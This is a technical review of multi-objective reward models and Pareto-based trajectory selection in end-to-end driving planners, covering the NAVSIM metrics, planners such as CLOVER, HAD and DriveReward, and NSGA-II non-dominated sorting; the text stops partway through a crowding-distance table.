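# Multi-objective reward models and Pareto-based trajectory selection in driving planners

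## Background: how a planner proposes and scores trajectories

A planner is the part of a self-driving system that outputs the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. In many recent planners, one neural network, the generator, produces a set of candidate trajectories, each a possible future path with timing. A second network, the reward model, scores them, and the car follows the best one. The main criteria are safety, progress and comfort, and a trajectory that does better on one often does worse on another. A multi-objective reward model scores each criterion separately instead of giving a single overall score. Some planners then use these scores to discard any candidate if another scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The remaining candidates form the Pareto front.

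### From camera images to one trajectory

An end-to-end planner is a single trainable system that turns raw sensor data into a trajectory. Older designs keep perception and planning in separate modules. Yao, Li and colleagues point out in *DriveSuprim* that this separation loses information between modules and lets errors in one carry over into the next.

*CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner with typical steps. A visual encoder network condenses images from four cameras into a set of feature vectors. The generator combines these vectors with the car's state and outputs 64 candidate trajectories. Each candidate covers four seconds of driving with eight poses, half a second apart, and each pose consists of a position (x, y) and a heading. The reward model takes each candidate's poses and the same feature vectors, and predicts how the candidate would do on collision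 avoidance, staying on the road, distance to other traffic, progress and comfort. A fixed formula combines these predictions into one score, and the planner outputs the candidate with the highest score.

Some planners score the same fixed vocabulary of trajectories in every scene, typically 8,192 obtained by clustering 700,000 recorded ones. *FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares this design with planners that generate candidates for each scene. A simulator can grade the whole vocabulary in advance for every training scene, which gives the reward model plenty to learn from, but the planner can never drive a path that is missing from the vocabulary. Planners that generate their own candidates can produce paths outside a fixed list, but they have usually had only one recorded path per scene to learn from, so many of their candidates are poor.

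### Why copying one human path is not enough

Imitation learning uses that recorded path as its training target. The network receives the sensor data from a moment of human driving and outputs a trajectory, and training reduces the distance between that trajectory and the path the driver took. The method is stable and uses data efficiently, and most end-to-end planners still start from it.

Its weakness is that distance from the human path is a poor measure of driving quality. A trajectory half a meter to the side of the driver's may clip a parked car, while one that brakes early may end up ten meters behind the driver and still be safe. Ang and colleagues note that a driver might reasonably hold speed, yield or brake in the same scene, but the recording contains only one of these, and training on it alone can pull all of a planner's candidates toward that behavior.

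Scoring by distance also rewards models that learn shortcuts. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, gives an example from the older nuScenes dataset, where about three quarters of the scenes are simple straight driving. A network given only the car's own recent motion, with no camera input, reached state-of-the-art distance errors on that dataset.

### NAVSIM: four seconds of replayed traffic

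NAVSIM scores a planner with a short simulation instead of measuring the distance to the human path. Its data come from a compact edition (about 120 hours) of nuPlan, a large collection of recorded city driving. For each test moment, the planner receives the real sensor data, the car's speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, straight or right. It returns one four-second trajectory. A simulator then steers a model car along that trajectory at ten steps per second, so the result reflects motion that a car could physically perform. All other road users repeat exactly what they did in the recording, so they do not brake for the simulated car or make room for it. The planner also cannot revise its plan during the simulation.

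Most recorded driving is too easy to be informative. A dummy planner that holds its speed and heading scores 79 out of 100 on the unfiltered data. The benchmark's builders therefore removed scenes in which the dummy scored above 80, as well as scenes in which the human driver scored below 80, which often indicates faulty annotation. About 103,000 training samples (navtrain) and 12,000 test samples (navtest) remain, and the dummy scores 20.6 on navtest.

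### The five sub-scores

Fixed rules, with no learned component, give each simulated drive five sub-scores between 0 and 1. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) define them in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* as follows:

No at-fault collision (NC) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 if it hits a vehicle, a pedestrian or a cyclist. The car is at fault if it hits something stationary, hits anything with its front, or makes contact with its side while in an intersection or across several lanes. Being hit from behind by a replayed car does not count.

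DAC, drivable area compliance, is 1 if every corner of the car stays on lanes, intersections or parking areas throughout, and 0 otherwise.

The time-to-collision (TTC) sub-score penalizes near misses. At every step, the simulator projects the car's motion in a straight line at constant speed and checks when it would hit something. The sub-score is 1 if that time always exceeds 0.9 seconds and 0 otherwise. Some papers, including *iPad* (2025), set the limit at one second, but the same trajectories pass because the projection advances in steps of 0.3 seconds.

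C, comfort, is 1 only if the whole trajectory stays within a set of limits based on human driving. *iPad* lists them:

- 4.89 m/s² of sideways acceleration, about half of gravity
- 2.40 m/s² of forward acceleration and 4.05 m/s² of braking
- 8.37 m/s³ of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and 4.13 m/s³ along the direction of travel
- 0.95 rad/s of turning rate and 1.93 rad/s² of change in that rate

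In practice this test separates very little. Li and colleagues found that it passes almost every candidate.

Ego progress (EP) is the distance the car covers along its route, divided by an estimate of how far it could have safely gone. The estimate comes from PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that won the 2023 nuPlan competition. PDM-Closed combines five target speeds with three sideways offsets, simulates the fifteen resulting proposals and keeps the best. NAVSIM caps the ratio at 1 and ignores low progress when the safe distance is under five meters, as in stopped traffic.

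DAC, TTC and C are pass-or-fail, NC has three possible values, and only EP varies continuously. Candidates with full marks on the other four metrics are ranked by EP alone.

### The combined score

NAVSIM version 1 merges the five into the Predictive Driver Model Score:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

Papers report the score multiplied by 100. A trajectory that passes every check and covers 84% of the safe distance scores (4.2 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.933, or 93.3. If it comes too close to another car and fails TTC, the score drops to 6.2 / 12 = 0.517, or 51.7. If it also clips a traffic cone, NC halves that to 25.8. If even one corner of the car leaves the drivable area, the score is 0, whatever the other values are.

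The weights 5, 5 and 2 come from PDM-Closed and the nuPlan competition. NAVSIM describes them as robust because the top three entries in its own 2024 challenge kept the same order under equal weights.

### Two limits on average scores

NAVSIM computes PDMS scene by scene and then takes the mean. Write S for the product NC × DAC and Q for the weighted part, (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12. Both lie between 0 and 1, so in any scene S × Q is no larger than S and no larger than Q. What holds in every scene also holds for the means:

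mean PDMS ≤ mean S, and mean PDMS ≤ mean Q

In *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) state this bound and conclude from it that progress cannot make up for poor safety.

Readers can also use the bound to check published tables. Q is a weighted sum, so its mean can be calculated from the mean sub-scores. Papers rarely print the mean of S, but it cannot exceed the mean NC or the mean DAC. Because TTC and C are at most 1, mean PDMS is at most (5 × mean EP + 7) / 12. A planner with a mean EP of 80 out of 100 therefore cannot score above 91.7, even if its other sub-scores are perfect.

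Putting the mean sub-scores into the PDMS formula does not generally give the mean PDMS, and *S2Planner* (2026) explicitly warns against this calculation. For example, TransFuser, a widely used baseline planner, has mean sub-scores on navtest of NC 97.7, DAC 92.8, TTC 92.8, C 100 and EP 79.2. The formula gives 80.1 for these means, while the true mean PDMS is 84.0. The true mean is higher because failures tend to occur in the same scenes, and a failed TTC cannot lower the score of a scene that already scores 0 for leaving the road.

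### Human drivers and PDM-Closed as reference points

The recorded human drivers score 94.8 on navtest, with 100 on NC, DAC and TTC, 99.9 on C and 87.5 on EP. The three scores are perfect because the builders removed every scene in which the human trajectory scored below 80, and a trajectory that fails NC, DAC or TTC can score at most 58.3. On the unfiltered data, human drivers score 90.9, with 97.0 on DAC and 97.9 on TTC.

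So nearly all of the gap between the human score of 94.8 and 100 comes from progress, because people drive less far in four seconds than PDM-Closed estimates they safely could. By the bound above, a planner can exceed the human score only if its mean EP is above about 87.5, which means covering more of the safe distance than people do. PDM-Closed itself scores only 89.1 in the results table of *Driving on Registers* (2026), although it uses the map and the true positions of other road users.

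Yao and colleagues measured how far better selection among the candidates could raise these scores. They took the trajectories that their reward model ranked highest and picked the best of them by true score. The top-ranked candidate scores 91.9, the best of the top four scores 94.5, and the best of the top sixteen scores 96.1. The best of the top 256 reaches 98.7, with an EP of 97.1. The set therefore usually contains trajectories that outscore the human driver, and the planner's difficulty is recognizing them. These results don't show whether those trajectories would also be better in traffic that reacts.

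### What EPDMS adds

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, presented version 2 of NAVSIM with an extended score:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

The weight of progress within the brackets falls from 5/12 to 5/16. The two limits on averages still apply, and S now has four factors instead of two. The supplementary material by Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) gives the thresholds for the new sub-scores.

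| Sub-score | Condition for a value of 1 | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| DDC, driving direction | Less than 2 m against oncoming traffic within any one second, outside intersections | 0.5 below 6 m, otherwise 0 |
| TLC, traffic lights | No corner of the car enters a zone under a red light | 0 |
| LK, lane keeping | The car is never more than 0.5 m off the lane center for longer than 2 s | 0 |
| HC, history comfort | The comfort limits hold for the plan joined to the preceding 1.5 s of human driving | 0 |
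| EC, extended comfort | Two successive plans differ, on average over their overlap, by less than 0.7 m/s² in acceleration, 0.5 m/s³ in jerk, 0.1 rad/s in turning rate and 0.1 rad/s² in its change | 0 |

HC replaces the old comfort test and penalizes plans that begin with a jolt. Unlike the other metrics, EC is computed from a pair of plans, so a reward model that looks at one candidate at a time cannot predict it. In Ye and colleagues' table, even human drivers score only 90.1 on EC and 94.5 on EPDMS overall.

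In version 2, a planner also loses no points on any sub-score for which the human driver scored 0 in the same scene. In one such scene, a truck hid a traffic light, and the dataset recorded the light as red when it was green. In another, the human passed close to a parked car on a narrow turn, which was safe and ordinary but failed TTC.

EPDMS scores are not always comparable across tests or papers. On navtest, papers report a single-stage score, as *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains, whereas the harder navhard test has two stages. Navhard combines 450 real scenes with 5,462 synthetic ones that start from nearby positions, other vehicles react to the car, and the final score is the product of the two stage scores. Scores are far lower on navhard. A camera-only variant of TransFuser scores 83.8 PDMS on navtest but 23.1 EPDMS on navhard. Even on navtest, papers do not always report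 the same total for the same planner. Li and colleagues list TransFuser at 76.7 EPDMS and Ye and colleagues list it at 84.0, with identical values for all nine sub-scores, so they must have used different versions of the calculation.

### Learning from a score: reinforcement learning and GRPO

Imitation learning can adjust the network's weights by working backward from the distance between the planned and recorded trajectories. This is not possible with the NAVSIM scoring rules, because map lookups, overlap checks and pass-or-fail limits have no useful gradient. The rules also require the future positions of other road users, which exist only in recordings. One remedy is to train a reward model to predict the sub-scores. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the network tries trajectories, receives a reward for each, and shifts its probabilities toward those with higher rewards. In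 the notation of *EvaDrive* (Jiao, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a policy π(a | s) gives the probability of trajectory a in scene s, and training maximizes the expected reward R(s, a).

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that the AI company DeepSeek developed for language models. For each scene, the planner samples a group of trajectories. Each trajectory's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four trajectories receive rewards of 0.93, 0.93, 0.52 and 0. Their advantages are about +0.88, +0.88, −0.20 and −1.56, so training makes the first two more likely and the other two less likely. The third becomes less likely even though it caused no collision, because its reward is below the group's mean. If all four rewards were equal, the scene would contribute nothing to the advantage-based part of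 the training. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain from changing a trajectory's probability, and it penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference version, often the one produced by imitation learning.

Standard GRPO needs one number per trajectory, and merging the sub-scores into one loses information. For example, a smooth trajectory that covers 60% of the safe distance and a harsh one that covers all of it but fails the comfort test both get a PDMS of 83.3 if they pass everything else. Jiao and colleagues object to this merging, and their planner keeps the sub-scores separate.

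## Reward models that give each criterion its own score

The NAVSIM scoring rules depend on the recorded future, which is not available to a car on the road, so the car needs a reward model trained to predict each sub-score from current sensor data. Every later step, from computing the Pareto front to choosing the final trajectory, relies on these predictions, so their errors carry over into the plan.

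### From camera images and a path to sub-scores

*Driving on Registers* describes the reward model of a planner named DrivoR, whose design CLOVER largely adopts. It works in four steps:

1. The image network produces 16 feature vectors for each of the four cameras, 64 in all.
2. A small network converts the eight poses of each candidate into a single vector.
3. A transformer, a type of network in which vectors exchange information, updates the candidate vectors in four rounds. In each round, a candidate's vector takes in information from the other candidates and then from the scene vectors.
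4. One small output network per criterion turns the candidate's final vector into a number between 0 and 1.

DrivoR has six outputs, one for each NAVSIM v1 sub-score and one for driving direction. CLOVER gives driving direction a weight of zero when it computes PDMS.

In the second step, DrivoR's reward model encodes each finished trajectory afresh rather than reusing the internal vector the generator has already computed for it. DrivoR also prevents the reward model's training signal from changing the generator, although the signal does reach the image network. In validation, a single network that both proposes and scores reaches 84.7 PDMS, separate networks without these two restrictions reach 86.8, and separate networks with them reach 90.0. Proposing relies on the front camera even in left turns, while scoring draws on the left or rear camera when a trajectory turns sharply or risks a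 collision. EvaDrive's reward model, as Jiao and colleagues describe it, instead works from the generator's internal features.

### Labels from the simulator

Developers produce training labels by running the rule-based simulator on many trajectories per scene and storing every sub-score. *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this a teacher-student arrangement. The simulator is the teacher and uses the recorded positions of all objects, while the network is the student and must predict the same sub-scores from sensor data alone.

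Hydra-MDP scores a fixed vocabulary of up to 8,192 trajectories. Grading them all in advance for every sample in navtrain yields about 840 million labeled trajectories. Most are bad, which is useful because a network trained only on good driving cannot learn to recognize a collision course.

Planners that generate their own candidates cannot prepare all labels in advance, because the candidates change as the generator learns. CLOVER runs the simulator during training, which takes four to five days on four GPUs.

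### Two training losses

Let y be the simulator's sub-score for criterion m and p the network's prediction. The regression loss adds up the squared errors:

L = Σₘ (pₘ − yₘ)²

Jiao and colleagues use this loss for EvaDrive. Hydra-MDP, DriveSuprim and DrivoR use binary cross-entropy:

L = −Σₘ [yₘ log pₘ + (1 − yₘ) log(1 − pₘ)]

In both cases, training minimizes the loss over all candidates and scenes. The losses differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. Suppose a trajectory leaves the road, so its true DAC is 0. For a prediction of 0.5, the squared error is 0.25 and the cross-entropy is 0.69. For a prediction of 0.99, they are 0.98 and 4.6. Squared error is at most 1 per criterion, while cross-entropy grows without limit as a wrong prediction becomes more confident.

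Both losses are lowest when the prediction equals the average label over all situations that give the network the same input. If a hidden cyclist would cause a collision in one of every twenty such situations, the best prediction for NC is 0.95. So for a pass-or-fail criterion, the output is an estimated probability of passing, not a measure of how good the trajectory is.

### Several outputs or one

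In experiments with Hydra-MDP and DrivoR, predicting sub-scores separately worked better than predicting PDMS directly. Hydra-MDP reached 83.0 PDMS with separate targets and 80.2 with the combined score as its only rule-based target. The second figure is below the 80.9 of a comparable planner that learned from imitation alone. DrivoR reached 90.0 with six outputs and 88.2 with one. Direct prediction does have an advantage in theory, because multiplying predicted sub-scores treats failures as independent, when they tend to occur together.

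Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the irregular distribution of PDMS. *Driving on Registers* suggests that the result of the formula is harder to learn than its components. Separate outputs also let developers reweight the criteria after training.

### From Hydra-MDP to DrivoR

Hydra-MDP won the 2024 NAVSIM challenge and established the basic design. It scores the whole vocabulary in a single pass, with one output per sub-score and another for similarity to human driving. It reached 86.5 PDMS with a standard image network, and a combination of three larger versions reached 91.0.

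Most of the 8,192 trajectories are obviously wrong, so training this way mainly teaches the network to reject easy cases and does little to help it distinguish a good trajectory from a similar one that fails. To address this, DriveSuprim, by Yao and colleagues, scores trajectories in two stages. The first stage rates the whole vocabulary and keeps the highest-scoring trajectories. A second transformer then rates these again, and its loss covers only them.

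DriveSuprim also softens the labels. Two nearly identical trajectories can have labels of 0 and 1 if one of them just crosses a limit. The planner keeps a second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the first, and lets that copy's prediction s shift the label y by at most δ:

ŷ = y + clip(s − y, −δ, δ)

With δ = 0.1, for instance, a label of 0 can rise to 0.1 and a label of 1 can fall to 0.9. The softened labels supplement the original ones.

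DriveSuprim's third change creates more examples of turns, because only 8% of the human trajectories in NAVSIM turn by more than 30 degrees. It shifts the camera view sideways, as if the car had rotated, and rotates the human trajectory to match. With all three changes, DriveSuprim reaches 93.5 PDMS.

Most of these reward models infer the outcome from the current scene alone. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) criticize this in *DriveReward* and point to WoTE, a 2025 planner that evaluates candidates using a small added world model, a network that forecasts how the scene will develop. WoTE scores 88.3 PDMS in the comparison by Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *HAD*.

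DrivoR replaces the fixed vocabulary with 64 candidates generated for each scene and reaches 93.7 PDMS. CLOVER keeps DrivoR's network design but changes the training, and reaches 94.5.

### How often the predictions are right

Ang and colleagues compared CLOVER's predicted PDMS with the true value for 64 candidate trajectories in each of 12,146 scenes, about 777,000 in all. They paired clearly good candidates (a true score of at least 0.95) with clearly bad ones (at most 0.50). The reward model ranked 94.72% of these pairs correctly.

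High predicted scores are also informative. Among candidates with a predicted score of 0.95 or more, 69.74% had a perfect true score, compared with 35.42% of all candidates. The average true score in this group was 0.975, and 96.69% had a true score of at least 0.90.

Choosing among good candidates is harder than separating good ones from bad. On average, about half of CLOVER's 64 candidates have a true score above 0.95, and only seven score below 0.50. A random pick would average 82.8 PDMS, the reward model's pick averages 94.5, and the best candidate averages 99.4. The reward model achieves about 70% of the possible gain over a random pick. These figures all use the combined score, so they don't show which sub-score was wrong when a ranking failed.

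A larger image network improves the reward model's choices only slightly on new scenes. Ang and colleagues fixed the set of candidate trajectories and trained only the reward model, using different image networks. With CLOVER's own small image network, the chosen trajectories scored 92.4 PDMS on the test scenes. With features from Wan2.2-5B, a video-generation model with five billion parameters, they scored 92.8. On the training scenes the scores were 95.0 and 97.7, so most of the larger model's gain there did not carry over to new scenes. These scores are not comparable with those of the full planner, but they suggest that model size is not the main obstacle.

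### HAD: separate reinforcement learning for each criterion

The outputs described so far learn to predict sub-scores. HAD adds a second set of outputs, also one per criterion, that learn which trajectories to prefer through reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues argue that a single merged reward is too coarse and can lead to reward hacking, in which a network increases its reward without driving better.

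HAD starts from 20 standard trajectories, adapts them to the scene and keeps the two most promising. It then makes 25 variants of each by combining five lengths, from 92% to 108% of the original, with five rotations between −6 and +6 degrees. A second network refines and scores all 50.

Reinforcement learning works on each group of 25. For every criterion m, the network's outputs become preferences pⱼ that add up to 1 over the group. HAD normalizes the true sub-scores rⱼ in the same way as GRPO, but for one criterion at a time:

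r̄ⱼ⁽ᵐ⁾ = (rⱼ⁽ᵐ⁾ − mean⁽ᵐ⁾) / std⁽ᵐ⁾

The objective multiplies preferences by normalized rewards and sums over trajectories and criteria, with a fixed weight α for each criterion:

J = Σₘ α⁽ᵐ⁾ Σⱼ pⱼ⁽ᵐ⁾ r̄ⱼ⁽ᵐ⁾

Suppose a group has four trajectories with progress scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the first leaves the road. Their normalized progress rewards are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and their normalized drivable-area rewards are about −1.73, +0.58, +0.58 and +0.58. Training teaches the progress output to favor the first trajectory and the drivable-area output to reject it. A merged PDMS would be 0 for that trajectory, so its good progress would not affect training.

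Normalization also gives every criterion the same spread within a group, so a progress difference of one percentage point in one group can count as much as a difference of thirty in another.

HAD merges the criteria at the end by combining all outputs into one score per trajectory. It then returns a weighted average of the 50 trajectories instead of picking one, so the car follows a path that the reward model has not scored.

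HAD avoids simulating each new trajectory by using the stored sub-scores of the most similar one in a vocabulary of 8,192. This cuts the time per reward from 0.245 to 0.004 seconds and total training time from 64.4 to 13.6 hours. The sub-scores become approximate, which matters most near a road edge, where a small sideways shift can change DAC from 1 to 0.

HAD's own comparisons on navtest support separate rewards:

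| Reinforcement learning in HAD | EPDMS |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3 |
| One output, rewarded with merged PDMS | 87.8 |
| One output per criterion | 88.6 |

Separate rewards made the planner slightly more cautious than the merged reward did, raising DAC from 96.7 to 97.3 and extended comfort from 84.5 to 86.2 while lowering progress from 88.1 to 87.4.

Comparisons with other planners are less clear. Yao and colleagues report that HAD scores 2.4 EPDMS points higher than DiffRefiner, an earlier planner. But DiffRefiner equals or beats HAD on all nine mean sub-scores in the same table, so the two totals probably come from different versions of the calculation.

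Yao and colleagues also tested a camera-only version in HUGSIM, a closed-loop test with photorealistic reconstructions of real streets. It completed 47.5% of the route on average, against 42.6% for the best earlier method, and scored 30.8 overall, against 28.9. However, it scored lower than that method on medium and hard scenarios. On navhard, the camera-only version reached only 32.3 EPDMS, compared with 39.5 for a small version of DriveSuprim. They attribute this result to visual noise in the synthetic images, which their image network handles poorly.

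### DriveReward: scoring with a vision-language model

A trajectory can pass all of NAVSIM's v1 checks and still go the wrong way. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the car should bear right at a fork, but a candidate that continues straight without hitting anything can still get a high PDMS. Their reward model, DriveReward-1B, therefore covers seven criteria: the five NAVSIM v1 sub-scores, command following and legality.

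DriveReward-1B is a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) with about one billion parameters. It receives the front camera image and text with the navigation instruction, the car's speed and acceleration, and the trajectory. It writes an explanation of what the trajectory would do, and then the scores. During training, an additional loss aligns some of its internal features with those of VGGT, a model of three-dimensional geometry, to improve its judgment of distances and road edges.

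Recorded driving contains few failures, so Chen and colleagues constructed them. For each scene, they collected the human trajectory, the outputs of existing planners, and trajectories that drivers in other scenes had followed from a similar state of motion. These borrowed trajectories may cause collisions in the new scene because obstacles such as parked cars are in different places.

The labels come from three sources. The NAVSIM simulator provides the five standard sub-scores. A rule scores command following as 1 if the trajectory ends within a set sideways distance of the human's endpoint and 0 otherwise. About 30% of the trajectories in the dataset fail this test. The much larger vision-language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scores legality from the image, giving 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 if it finds neither.

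Qwen also writes the explanations that DriveReward-1B learns to imitate. Chen and colleagues give Qwen images that show the trajectory and mark where it hits a vehicle or leaves the road, but they train DriveReward-1B on unmarked images. The paper gives two sizes for the dataset, 200,000 and 300,000 samples.

The test uses 5,000 samples from the NAVSIM test set. The first column of figures below gives the best result on each criterion among six general vision-language models without special training. The second gives the results for InternVL3-1B, the model DriveReward-1B builds on, after training on the same dataset.

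| Criterion | Best general model | InternVL3-1B, trained | DriveReward-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision, accuracy | 64.2% | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| Drivable area, accuracy | 63.9% | 75.6% | 81.2% |
| Command following, accuracy | 80.1% | 95.5% | 99.9% |
| Legality, accuracy | 80.6% | 92.2% | 97.6% |
| Progress, mean absolute error | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

The written explanations contribute a lot. Without them, collision accuracy drops to 71.3% and the progress error rises to 0.42.

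The two highest figures need some caution. Qwen supplied the legality labels, so 97.6% measures agreement with Qwen rather than with traffic law. Violations are also rare, so a model could score well by nearly always answering 1. On collisions and road edges, DriveReward-1B is wrong in about one case in five. A progress error of 0.23 shifts a predicted PDMS by almost 10 points when all other sub-scores are correct.

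The test omits the comfort score, which is nearly always 1, and time to collision, which Chen and colleagues consider adequately covered by the collision score. But a near miss passes the collision check, so the test does not show whether the model can detect near misses.

DriveReward-1B is useful as a training reward despite these errors. Reinforcement learning with its predicted PDMS raised the NAVSIM score of a two-billion-parameter planner from 80.8 to 82.2 and that of an eight-billion-parameter planner from 85.6 to 86.8. Training with the true, rule-based PDMS raised the scores to 83.3 and 87.9, so the learned reward gave a little over half as much improvement. Adding the predicted command-following and legality scores to the true PDMS made no difference to the smaller planner's score and raised the larger one's by another 0.5 points, while progress fell slightly for both planners.

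Chen and colleagues also used the model to select trajectories. AdaThinkDrive, a planner that scores 90.3 on its own, produced four candidates per scene. Perfect selection would have raised its score to 93.0, but selection by DriveReward-1B raised it only to 90.5. Progress rose from 84.4 to 87.1, while the collision score fell from 98.4 to 98.0, drivable area from 97.8 to 97.5 and time to collision from 95.2 to 94.1. The small overall gain therefore came from faster driving, despite more safety failures. A plausible reason the result differs from training is that errors partly average out over many training updates, whereas a single error in selection can decide which of the four candidates the car follows.

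### Where the predictions fail

If every prediction is within ε of the true score, and the true scores of good and bad candidates are more than 2ε apart, no bad candidate can outrank a good one. Ang and colleagues found that CLOVER meets this condition in only 10.64% of scenes when ε is the largest error in each scene. It meets the condition in 82.37% when ε is the error that 90% of predictions stay within, although this second check defines the good and bad groups differently. In most scenes, most predictions are close enough to the true scores, but at least one error is too large to rule out a bad candidate outranking a good one.

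Selection makes errors in predicted scores more harmful. A planner that picks the highest of 64 predictions tends to pick overrated trajectories, and just one can displace a good trajectory. Adding candidates creates more chances for this to happen. Increasing their number from 32 to 64 raised CLOVER's PDMS from 93.9 to 94.5, but increasing it to 96 lowered PDMS to 94.4. Ang and colleagues suggest that ranking becomes harder with more candidates.

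These reward models are also weak on criteria whose labels are missing or uninformative. CLOVER's reward model has no output for extended comfort, which depends on two successive plans. When CLOVER selects trajectories by predicted score alone, it scores 35.0 on that criterion, compared with about 90 for human drivers.

Ordinary comfort has a label, but almost every trajectory in NAVSIM passes, so a model learns little from the label. This may explain why comfort fell in Chen and colleagues' experiments on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in a driving simulator. Reinforcement learning with rule-based PDMS raised the overall driving score from 40.2 to 55.0 but lowered the comfort score from 42.9 to 14.8. With DriveReward-1B's predicted PDMS, the driving score rose to 51.4 and comfort fell to 19.2. No simulator rule covers what individual passengers find pleasant or alarming, so labels for that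 would have to come from people.

The third problem is that a generator trained with the reward model learns to produce trajectories that score well, including ones the reward model overrates. When Ang and colleagues updated CLOVER's generator and reward model together instead of alternating between them, PDMS fell below 10.

CLOVER also derives a limit on how quickly the reward model's predictions can deteriorate. For scores between 0 and 1, the average error on new candidates is at most the average error on the old ones plus the share of the candidate distribution that has changed. If the average error is 0.03 and an update changes 5% of the distribution, the new average error is at most 0.08. Without retraining, these shifts add up from one update to the next. CLOVER therefore retrains the reward model on true sub-scores of the generator's latest candidates before each update of the generator.

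## Pareto dominance: which candidate trajectories survive

Computing the Pareto front lets a planner rule out some candidates without deciding how much progress is worth a given loss of safety or comfort. Whether the sub-scores are graded or pass-or-fail strongly affects how many candidates remain and whether they include cautious ones.

### Dominance and the front

Write rₘ(a) for the sub-score of trajectory a on criterion m. Trajectory a dominates trajectory b if

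rₘ(a) ≥ rₘ(b) for every m, and rₘ(a) > rₘ(b) for at least one m

The Pareto front of a candidate set 𝒜 is

𝒫 = {a ∈ 𝒜 : no b ∈ 𝒜 dominates a}

Both CLOVER and EvaDrive use this definition. Under it, two candidates with identical reward vectors do not dominate each other, so neither removes the other. If a dominates b and b dominates c, then a also dominates c. The front is therefore never empty, and for every discarded candidate it contains one at least as good on every criterion.

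Whether a candidate is on the Pareto front depends on the other candidates in the set. If all 64 candidates cause a collision, at least one is still on the front. A candidate with the single highest value on one criterion always survives, however poor its other sub-scores are. Only the order of the values on each criterion matters, so squaring every progress score would leave the front unchanged, although it would change a weighted sum.

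Pareto dominance suits driving because the main criteria often conflict. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, note that slower speeds and yielding are typically safer but less efficient. They add that customers will not accept unlimited delay, and that driving far more cautiously than people do can be unsafe. They use the Pareto front to compare whole planning methods by the combinations of safety and efficiency each achieves in simulated freeway driving. EvaDrive and CLOVER use it to compare candidate trajectories for a single moment.

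Keeping only the candidates on the Pareto front leaves the highest PDMS in the set unchanged. PDMS never falls when a sub-score rises, so a dominating candidate scores at least as high as any candidate it dominates. Computing the front therefore does not improve a planner that picks the candidate with the highest PDMS. It makes a difference only if the planner uses the front in another way, such as to choose by different weights or to guide the generator.

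### An example with six candidates

Suppose a reward model gives six candidates the following graded sub-scores:

| Candidate | Safety | Progress | Comfort | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.98 | none |
| B | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.95 | none |
| C | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | none |
| D | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.60 | none |
| E | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 | B |
| F | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.70 | C |

B dominates E because it is safer, faster and smoother, and C dominates F for the same reason. The front consists of A, B, C and D. From A to D, progress rises while safety and comfort fall, so each of the four is better than any other on at least one criterion. The front therefore includes both the most cautious candidate and the most aggressive one, and dominance does not rank either above the other.

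### Fast non-dominated sorting

EvaDrive computes its front with a procedure from NSGA-II, the second version of the non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm. A genetic algorithm improves a population of solutions over many generations by recombining and altering the better ones. NSGA-II, which Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, introduced, has to rank the whole population, so it sorts the solutions into successive fronts:

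1. For each candidate, count how many others dominate it, and list the candidates it dominates.
2. Put every candidate with a count of zero into the first front.
3. Go through the lists of the first front's members and subtract one from the count of each candidate on them. Candidates whose count reaches zero form the second front.
4. Repeat with the second front, and continue until every candidate has a place.

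In the example, A to D start with a count of zero, and E and F start with a count of one. B's list contains E and C's list contains F, so both counts drop to zero in the third step, and E and F form the second front. A seventh candidate G with sub-scores (0.90, 0.65, 0.65) would start with a count of four, because B, C, E and F all dominate it. Processing the first front would lower G's count to two, and processing the second would lower it to zero, so G would be in the third front.

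Comparing the candidates takes little computation. Sixty-four candidates make 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs, and each pair needs at most one comparison per criterion, so three criteria need at most 6,048 comparisons and five need at most 10,080. In general, the work grows with M × N², where M is the number of criteria and N the number of candidates. The older method that Deb and colleagues replaced compared the remaining candidates again for each front, so its work could grow with M × N³. For five criteria and 64 candidates, M × N² is about 20,000 and M × N³ about 1.3 million. The faster method needs more memory, because its lists can hold up to about N² entries.

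A computer makes 10,000 such comparisons in well under a millisecond. By contrast, CLOVER takes about 110 milliseconds per scene to propose and score its 64 candidates on a data-center GPU, according to Ang and colleagues.

A planner that needs only the first front can stop after the second step. The pseudo-code for EvaDrive sorts all 64 candidates into fronts but uses only the first. NSGA-II needs the later fronts because it merges parents and offspring into a population of 2N and must cut it back to N. It keeps whole fronts in order of rank until the next one doesn't fit.

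### Crowding distance

NSGA-II chooses which members of that last front to keep by crowding distance, which measures how far a candidate is from its neighbors on the same front. For each criterion, it sorts the front by sub-score and assigns an infinite distance to the candidates with the lowest and highest values. Every other candidate receives the difference between its two neighbors' sub-scores, divided by the range of the criterion. A candidate's crowding distance is the sum of these values over all criteria, and NSGA-II prefers candidates with larger sums.

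On the front A to D, A and D are at the ends of every sorted list, so their distance is infinite. The other two compare as follows:

| Criterion | B | C |
|---|---|---|
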